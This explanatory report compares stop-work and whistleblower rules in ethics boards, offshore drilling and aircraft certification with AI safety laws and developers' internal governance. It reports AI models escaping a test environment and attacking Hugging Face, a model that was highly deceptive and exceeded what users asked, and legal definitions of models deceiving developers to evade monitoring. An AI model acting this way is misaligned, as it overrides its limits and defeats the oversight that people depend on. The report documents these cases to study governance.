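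An ethics board has no outside body to correct it quickly, so its errors last longer. Green's 286 days were spent on a study that nearly every site eventually approved. Months of careful review may well be worth it for a trial of an untested drug, where a mistake could kill volunteers, but a proposal for a questionnaire can wait just as long. The board suffers little from such delays, but it will face questions from the press if it approves a study that kills someone.

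In the launch example, a month's delay costs the developer $20 million, or about $670,000 a day. If the head of security could hold the launch and an outside expert ruled within two days, a wrongful hold would cost about $1.3 million. That lower cost would justify holding launches at a lower level of danger. But the expert would have only two days to judge whether 3 failures in 200 trials mattered. A Swedish inspector can usually see that a machine has no guard, but there may be no equally quick way to tell whether a model is safe.

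The evidence doesn't reliably show how many dangerous projects any of these four systems stops for each harmless one it delays. Researchers can measure the delays ethics boards cause, and the number of disputes in Sweden is known, but the benefits remain mostly unmeasured. A fast decision on a narrow question has the best chance of being worthwhile, since even a fairly small benefit would outweigh the delay.

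### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers. BP operated the well, while Transocean owned the rig and employed much of its crew. Company policy let anyone on board stop a job that looked unsafe, but nobody did so in time.

A presidential commission reported in 2011 that the crew had missed a clear warning several hours before the explosion. They had sealed the bottom of the well with cement, and to test the seal they reduced the pressure inside the well. If the cement held, the pressure should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. Some of the crew explained this as a harmless "bladder effect", caused by heavy fluid pressing on a rubber seal. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow for 30 minutes, and accepted the result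 at about 8 p.m., less than two hours before the well blew out.

The commission found no standard procedure from BP or the government for running this test or interpreting it. No rule required anyone on the rig to call engineers on shore when the readings disagreed. Other companies also had relevant information. Halliburton, the cement contractor, had laboratory results suggesting that its cement mixture was unstable. Transocean had come close to a similar blowout in the North Sea four months earlier but had not passed on the lesson to this crew.

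Fear may also have played a part. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the explosion, 46% of respondents felt some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, although the survey also found the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety. The project was also weeks late and costing BP about $1 million a day. A worker would have needed a good deal of confidence to stop the job and repeat a test that two BP managers had accepted.

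Still, money alone does not explain the decision. BP eventually put the cost of the disaster at about $65 billion. If another day of testing would have prevented the blowout, it was worth $1 million to BP as long as the chance of disaster was above 1 in 65,000. The managers evidently thought the risk was lower than that. A right to stop work helps only if someone recognises the danger, and protecting workers from retaliation does not help them recognise it.

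#### The rule that followed

In 2013 the federal offshore safety regulator made stop-work authority a legal requirement. Operators must give all workers the responsibility and authority to stop work or refuse a task, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so at once. Operators must also train workers in the procedure.

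Work may resume when the person on the facility with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is over, and someone must record that decision in writing. This person is part of the operation, whereas a disputed stop in Sweden goes to an outside inspector. An offshore worker can report unsafe conditions to the regulator, but the rule does not require work to stay stopped until the regulator responds.

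This rule would probably have changed little on 20 April, since the crew thought the well was sealed. A separate rule seems more relevant. Operators must now submit their pressure test procedure and the criteria for passing to the regulator in advance. If a test fails, they must correct the problem, contact the regulator and get approval for the retest. This is a direct mandate, but it also helps a dissenter, because a worker who sees 1,400 on the gauge can point to a written limit instead of arguing about the bladder effect.

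### Boeing's certifiers

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees decide on its behalf whether a design meets the safety rules. If one of these employees refuses to sign, the company cannot get the approval that depends on that signature unless the problem is resolved. The FAA used to appoint many of them and deal with them directly. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them.

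In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the certifying employees who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House transportation committee, which published the figures in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX. People under pressure may have been more likely to respond, or more afraid to, so the true share is uncertain. But even half of 39% would be a lot, because these employees' signatures replace the government's.

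Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the certifying employees knew about this test, but found no evidence that they told the FAA.

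The survey does not show that pressure from managers caused this silence. It covers certifying employees in general, and the committee did not establish that managers had told these particular employees to keep quiet. The employees may have believed Boeing's assumption that ordinary pilots would react faster. The FAA also lacked other information it needed. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Pressure from managers was probably one of several reasons why a system that required many signatures failed to stop a dangerous design.

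#### The 2020 law against interference

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with an employee who certifies on the FAA's behalf. Interference includes harassment, berating and threats meant to influence the employee's decisions. It also includes giving her duties that conflict with her certification work, so the act covers some of the quieter methods Braithwaite and Waldman described. A supervisor who breaks the rule can personally face a civil penalty, and the manufacturer must report interference to the FAA.

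The act also requires the FAA to approve each certifying employee and gives these employees advisers within the agency, so an engineer who disagrees with her manager has a named official to call. This may matter more than the penalty, because a threat is hard to prove and she can call before anyone signs.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same act reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees and reduced the opportunities for interference. The panel still saw room for retaliation, especially in decisions about pay and the order of layoffs. A manager can rank an engineer near the bottom in the next round of layoffs without ever mentioning a disputed signature, and the engineer, like Trevor Murray at UBS, would then have to prove the reason for the ranking.

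### Which powers do insiders use?

Six well-known systems suggest that four features make stop authority more likely to work, but no study has tested the features separately.

| Holder of the power | Defined thing to approve | Routine moment of decision | Outside body settles disputes | Identity beyond the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | A study | Before it begins | No | Research professions and an outside member |
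| Dispatcher | A flight | Before departure | No | Personal licence |
| Qualified person | A batch | Before sale | No, but the regulator learns of sudden replacements | Scientific qualification |
| Swedish representative | No | No | Yes, usually within a day | Union |
| Offshore worker in 2010 | No | No | No | Weak |
| Boeing certifier | A design finding | Before approval | The FAA, at a distance | Engineering, but Boeing managed the role |

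The first two features matter because they make the insider decide. A dispatcher has to judge every flight and can do so without interrupting anyone. Refusing to sign can still be unpleasant, but her manager knew she would have to decide. A worker on a rig had to notice a danger, choose a moment and halt a job that everyone else was content to continue. The coal miner who examines each area before a shift has the same advantage as the dispatcher, since any danger sign he posts results from an inspection he had to make anyway.

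Swedish representatives lack both of these features but still stop work about a hundred times a year, counting only disputed cases. A union backs them, and an inspector can rule within a day on whether they were right. The rapid ruling probably makes managers more willing to tolerate a stop and representatives more willing to risk one. But the unusual strength of Swedish unions may also explain the number of stops, and the same law might produce far fewer in a country where unions are weaker.

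Boeing is a difficult case because its certifiers had all four features to some degree. Each had a specific finding to sign, engineering training and a regulator to turn to. But Boeing decided their pay and promotion, and the FAA was too distant to help much. A qualified person also depends on her employer for her salary, so that dependence alone does not ruin the arrangement, but it may be more dangerous at a company that dominates its industry. A European pharmacist can move to many other drug companies, while an engineer in Seattle who certifies large airliners has only one obvious employer.

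How often insiders use their power to stop work can also be misleading. A qualified person who certifies 500 batches a year and never refuses one may work at an excellent factory, or she may have stopped reading the files. A regulator could find out by slipping weak samples in among the good ones, as Braithwaite's quality manager did. The congressional investigators tested ethics boards in much the same way with their invented gel, and one board in three approved it.

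## What does AI law now give to safety staff?

None of the main AI laws gives employees the power to stop unsafe operations, as airline dispatchers and Swedish safety representatives can. American states have mostly protected safety staff from retaliation and required employers to follow the safety rules they publish. That requirement may matter more than the protection, because it can make a safety objection a report of illegal conduct. The European Union has more detailed guidance on how developers should organise their safety staff, but only in a voluntary code.

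### California's SB 53

SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA) took effect in January 2026. It gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The head of security in the launch example almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and notices a danger by chance may not.

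A covered employee can report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act's rules for developers. She needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives developers' incident reports. A company lawyer with no responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify as a recipient either.

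Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous reports. Every month, the company must tell the person who made a report what it has found and done. At least once a quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require companies to reply to people who use its hotlines. But the directors may not see a report until long after Monday's launch. And if only five people saw the results of the 200 trials, the chief executive can probably guess who wrote the report.

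If the company retaliates, the employee can sue under the same burden of proof as in Sarbanes-Oxley cases, and the court can make the company pay her lawyers if she wins. The court can also issue an early order against the retaliation, such as one that keeps her in her job during the case. To get this order, she must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Because the order covers only the retaliation, the company could obey it and still launch the model. But for someone like Trevor Murray, who spent almost fourteen years on his case against UBS, an early order might have been worth more than a large award at the end.

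### A skipped test and an inadequate one

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An employee can therefore report such a breach as a violation of state law, whereas before it would have violated only company policy.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that before every release it will test whether the finished model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. A safety lead learns that her colleagues tested only an earlier version and objects that the company skipped a required evaluation. If she is right, releasing the model breaks the law, and she does not have to show that anyone is in danger. If the company then announces that it followed its framework, she can also report that as a false statement.

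Now suppose the company did test the finished model, and it failed to complete the attack in any of 200 trials. The safety lead objects that 200 trials are too few. No successes in 200 is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%, and at that rate someone who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 150 times. This objection may well be more important than the first. But the company promised only to run a test and didn't specify how many trials, so it has kept its promise. The safety lead would have to rely on SB 53's other ground, which requires a reasonable belief that the release created a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

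The law requires a framework to describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before a release, so she might still have a violation to report if the framework promises a review and nobody carried one out. If the company publicly claimed that testing had ruled out the danger, she could also argue that the claim was misleading, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

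A dispute of roughly this kind arose within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards applied in fewer cases, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 would probably have protected a safety employee who made the same complaint, because a reasonable belief is enough. To collect a penalty, however, the attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI's reading was wrong.

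A precise framework therefore helps an internal dissenter more than a vague one. If the company's protocols for catastrophic risk barred the release of any model that gives up passwords in more than 1% of trials, the head of security's 3 in 200, or 1.5%, would be a breach. A promise to keep such failures at "an acceptable level" would not help her. Bamberger and Mulligan heard the opposite from American privacy officers, who gained influence from a vague law. Their bosses feared how the FTC would interpret that law, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework and interprets it first.

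Developers can also change their frameworks. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Management could apparently weaken a rule and launch within days, before explaining the change, though the prospect of embarrassment when it does explain might prevent this. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer and colleagues, 2026), California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

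The penalty for even a clear violation may be too small to change the company's decision. In the earlier example, launching a month sooner was worth $20 million to the company. If it were certain to pay the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, it would still come out $19 million ahead. The safety lead would have to hope that management also feared bad publicity, a lawsuit from customers or a reputation for breaking the law.

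### Who is left out

Much of the criticism of SB 53 concerns who counts as a covered employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. On this reading, most staff at an AI company have no protection because they do not manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

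Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that every employee can report a violation of SB 53, and only reports about a catastrophic risk itself are reserved for a smaller group of employees. The law's text supports this reading, because it preserves Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, to a superior or to a colleague with authority to investigate. That section would protect a salesperson who reported that the company had skipped a required evaluation, but one who only thought the evaluation was inadequate would probably have no protection.

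Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. An engineer could therefore refuse to release a model if the company had not run a test it promised in its framework. This protection comes closer to stop authority than anything in SB 53, but it covers only her own work, and management can ask another engineer to release the model.

Outside evaluators are less protected. Ganz and Koch say legislators cut protections for evaluators at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from telling the company's board or a regulator about a danger the company has ignored. This gap is serious because evaluators may be the only outsiders who have tested a model before release.

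Protection also does little good if the official who receives a report does not understand it. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch's organisation, which supports AI whistleblowers, ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents. The attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

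### The first year

The biggest test of SB 53 so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

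Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it reaches the catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

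In November the state sued OpenAI over the attack, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law also covers business conduct that other statutes make illegal. But the citations suggest that California's lawyers found older and broader laws more useful than the one written for frontier developers. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public.

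Nobody outside the government knows how many employees have used the new protections. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general's first annual summary of them is due in January 2027. If it shows few reports, companies may be fixing problems internally, or their employees may still be afraid to speak.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. Outsiders cannot test these models or read the summaries, so an employee may be the only person able and willing to notice that a summary is wrong.

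The safety framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. If it promised that no experimental model could reach the internet during tests, an employee who saw one do so could report a violation. If it promised only to "manage" the risk, she would have to show that she reasonably feared a catastrophe.

It is unclear how much a better law would have helped in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, no employee could have warned anyone that day. But the state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped the test environment. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing whistleblower law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government.

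The EU has a similar gap. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the European market. The recitals, which explain how to read the act, generally exclude a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's duty to publish and follow a framework, but the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no whistleblower section. An early version had one that covered contractors as well as employees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Alex Bores, defended its removal by saying that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

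Bores has a good argument, because section 740 of New York's labour law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They do not have to believe that the danger could cause 50 casualties. Someone who works in New York may therefore have broader protection than a covered employee in California, though most major developers are in California.

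The bill lost two other provisions that would have helped a dissenter. One would have required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, according to the National Law Review. The other would have banned developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, the safety lead's second objection, that the evaluation was inadequate, would have been much closer to alleging that the company was breaking the law. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and left developers with a duty to report their assessment of the risk.

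Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), passed in 2026, copies California's whistleblower section almost word for word and adds the state emergency agency to the authorities that a covered employee can contact. But it omits California's rules on court orders, lawyers' fees and burden of proof. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that both the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits. The Illinois penalty clause also does not mention retaliation, so a dismissed employee has to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

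That older act may be the better protection. It covers any employee who believes in good faith that something at work is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they tell only their supervisor. SB 315 also amended it to cover any violation of the new AI rules. As in New York, the general law can protect employees who object to a danger that is lawful and less than catastrophic.

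From 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the company followed the rules and assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry them out. Bank supervisors made a similar assessment when they told Silicon Valley Bank's board that its risk department lacked authority. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report, so the auditor can publicly embarrass a company whose safety chief has little real authority. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who cannot order it to change anything.

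California does not require AI audits. But in September 2026 it set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These systems could make it easier to require audits later.

### The European Union's act and code

The AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects workers, contractors and former employees who report violations. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel. As in California, a worker's position is strongest when she can name a rule that the company broke. The EU's AI Office accepts reports through its own channel, but the directive would probably do little to protect someone in San Francisco with an American employment contract.

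The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) deals more directly with power inside the company. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, signatories agree to define who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the company. Part of the board oversees those risks, and an executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company manages them. This executive may not also run research or product development. Signatories also promise to give the responsible staff enough money, people, information and computing power.

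This is the nearest thing in AI law to a protected office. It would prevent the head of product in the launch example from also checking the launch for risk. But unlike the EU's banking rules, the code does not restrict dismissal of the risk executive, and a company can decline to sign it, as Meta did.

The code's signs of a healthy risk culture also include not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks from a model. This applies whether or not the company has broken a rule, so it covers the safety lead's complaint about an inadequate evaluation, but it protects her less than a right she could enforce in court.

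European fines are much larger than American ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. Even a 10% chance of that fine would cost $30 million on average, more than the $20 million gained by launching a month early. An employee who can credibly say that a launch would violate the AI Act therefore has more leverage than one who can cite only SB 53.

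### The signature that California vetoed

California nearly adopted a form of certification in 2024. SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to describe what the signing officer had reviewed and which tests supported the statement, and to assess the risk that following the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

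That last requirement would have helped the safety lead with her second objection. The chief technology officer could not have answered her complaint about the 200 trials just by saying that the company had run the promised test, because the statement had to address whether the protocol was good enough. The officer would also have had a reason to ask her for a written assurance first, much as finance chiefs collect signatures from subsidiaries, and she could have refused to give it.

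The signature would have been weaker than the one on a company's accounts. An earlier version of the bill exposed the signer to prosecution for perjury, but legislators removed this in August 2024 after the industry objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost, not by how people used them. Its successor, SB 53, contains no signed statement, and an analysis for the California Legislature described it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

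### The federal bill

The strongest proposal for American whistleblowers is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide when they report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

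Sayidali and colleagues consider this standard much broader than California's because it does not require a catastrophic danger. Whether the leaked passwords would qualify might depend on who the customers were, and a hospital would make a stronger case than a photo editor. The wording is slightly awkward for someone reporting a new danger to her own boss, because the company has not yet had a chance to fail to respond. A court would probably protect her anyway, but Congress could easily make clear that she is covered.

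Under the bill, a whistleblower who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, even if she had complained only to a supervisor. Since the *Digital Realty* decision, a finance employee who reports only internally cannot get double back pay under Dodd-Frank. The bill would avoid rewarding employees for going to the government first. It would also prevent companies from using contracts to make employees give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

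The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In June 2026 two of the bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. None of the three was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

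### Forms of rule that AI law still lacks

None of the three state acts or the EU rules for general-purpose models gives safety staff the authority to stop work, requires a report when they are overruled, or requires certification by a company officer.

| Form of rule | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | No | No | Only the outside auditor signs | No |
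| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Through general labour law | Yes | Yes |
| Protected office | No | No | No, but auditors assess senior staff's authority | Partly, in the voluntary code |
| Stop authority | No | No | No | No |
| Overruling report | No | No | No | No |

The EU's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, require someone to sign a declaration that the system meets the legal requirements, but that person signs on behalf of the company. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it, which lets them deal with a malfunction but gives them no right to overrule their own management. These duties will not apply before December 2027.

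The anonymous channel under California's SB 53 comes close to an overruling report, because directors see both the employee's concern and the company's response. But the duty to inform them covers only reports made through that channel. If the head of security objects openly at the launch meeting and the chief executive overrules her, SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the board. If she also reports a violation of the framework anonymously, the company must tell the directors within the quarter.

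New York may be best placed to require a personal signature from AI developers' staff. The RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services power to write rules and to consider further reporting requirements for developers. The department already makes banks and insurers file an annual cybersecurity statement that their security officers sign. It could propose a similar statement for AI developers, including the option to admit which rules they had missed. However, a developer might argue in court that a power to require reports does not extend to personal signatures.

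## What have cautious insiders at AI developers been able to do?

No AI law lets safety staff stop a launch, but a few developers have given people inside the company that power, in OpenAI's case under pressure from two state attorneys general. Most of these people are directors and senior executives, so the staff who test the models usually have to persuade one of them to block a release.

### Who can hold back a model

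OpenAI consists of a nonprofit and a company that the nonprofit controls. The nonprofit has a safety and security committee of four directors, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. When OpenAI adopted this two-part structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions in return for not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

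In the launch example, the head of product might argue that 3 failures in 200 trials were within the limit in the company's framework. OpenAI's committee could accept that argument and still hold the model back. But the head of security would not have the authority to do this herself, and the agreement gives employees no right to bring an objection to the committee.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and the company's management cannot overrule it. The board could presumably narrow the committee's powers, but it would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change. The committee's power comes from contracts, not from a statute about AI. The attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to court in San Francisco, but an employee probably cannot, because the agreement applies only to the parties that signed it.

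Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024, a move that Fortune (2025) said was seen as giving it more independence. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings. The Delaware terms required that within a year at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had not named one. Every nonprofit director except Kolter still served on the company's board. The company's charter requires directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety, which may be hard for directors who also approve the budget.

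The coalition also found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The committee's members are part-time, so they probably depend on the company's employees to tell them what is wrong with a model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy creates a responsible scaling officer, a staff member who oversees compliance with the policy. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is harder to intimidate than a hired compliance officer, but he also has more to lose if the company falls behind its competitors. The post exists only in company policy, which the board can amend.

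The other check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees should have no financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), that number was to rise from one of five directors to three, a majority. The company's charter creates the shares, so management cannot abolish this power by rewriting a policy. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

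Electing directors is a slow way to influence an imminent launch, but the trust also has some narrower powers under company policy. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that both the board and the trust must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. A veto is sensible here because any company in a race can make this argument about almost any model.

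Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to internal councils for approval. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, has led one of these councils. Google chooses the members and could presumably overrule them, because the councils' authority comes from company policy.

| Holder | Who chooses the holder | Who can overrule or weaken it | Basis |
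|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, with notice to California | Contract |
| Anthropic's scaling officer | The company | The board, by changing the policy | Company policy |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | A large majority of shareholders | Corporate charter, plus company policy |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | Google's management | Company policy |

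### Delays

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic of the restructuring, Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence appeared in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

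Kolter was under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which has strong reason to be sceptical, accepts his testimony as evidence that the committee uses its power. But OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays that cause management little difficulty.

More delays followed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Some people in the industry credited an open letter from employees, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The incidents are a simpler explanation, since they happened just before the pauses and both companies gave them as the reason.

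OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the best candidate for a launch that safety staff stopped. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of staying within authorised limits and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International (2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

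Staff found the problem and the company acted on it, but it is less clear whether they had to overcome any opposition. No public account establishes who made the decision, whether the safety committee took part, or whether any executive wanted to launch anyway. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, a second scandal would have been very damaging to OpenAI. In the earlier model, a chief executive who already expects a large loss waits even without a memo.

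There is even less evidence that dissent led to Anthropic's delay in November. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (the files that contain the trained model) harder to steal. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the passage of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes only that "we" decided. Security staff may have pressed for the delay for months, or Amodei may have had the idea himself.

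### The promise to pause

Nine months before that delay, Anthropic had dropped the commitment in its original 2023 policy to stop training or releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. The change came in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and also turned some of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

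Anthropic argued that the risk depends on what every developer does, so if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the old rule discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

That second argument matters for internal dissenters. Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic thinks a model has probably crossed the line. Under the old policy, her finding might have delayed the company by months, so her colleagues would have had good reason to ask whether she was sure. Under the new one, the finding goes into a report and development may continue. She can report honestly with less disruption to the company, but doing so also achieves less.

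Williams and Freund, two researchers on AI governance, disliked Anthropic's policy change at first, mainly because it made the company more likely to release an unacceptably dangerous model. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, probably more than it would if it published a report admitting high risk and then proceeded. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. A footnote in the old policy also let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. They still criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was firmer than it was.

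Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had spent years funding research on the dangers of AI and defended the change at length, so this was not simply a defeat of safety staff by management. But other employees lost an argument they could have used. A security officer who wanted to stop a training run in 2026 could no longer say, as she could have in 2025, that the company had promised to. She could say only that the company was free to stop, which an April amendment confirmed.

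In return, Anthropic's new policy gives staff with ordinary clearance access to the full risk reports, so many employees can compare what the company knows with what it publishes. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. In February, Anthropic also expanded its reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which helps employees who are uneasy but not ready to accuse a colleague.

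### The removal of Sam Altman

The most powerful insiders to challenge an AI developer's chief executive were four OpenAI directors, who dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman returned five days later, after more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

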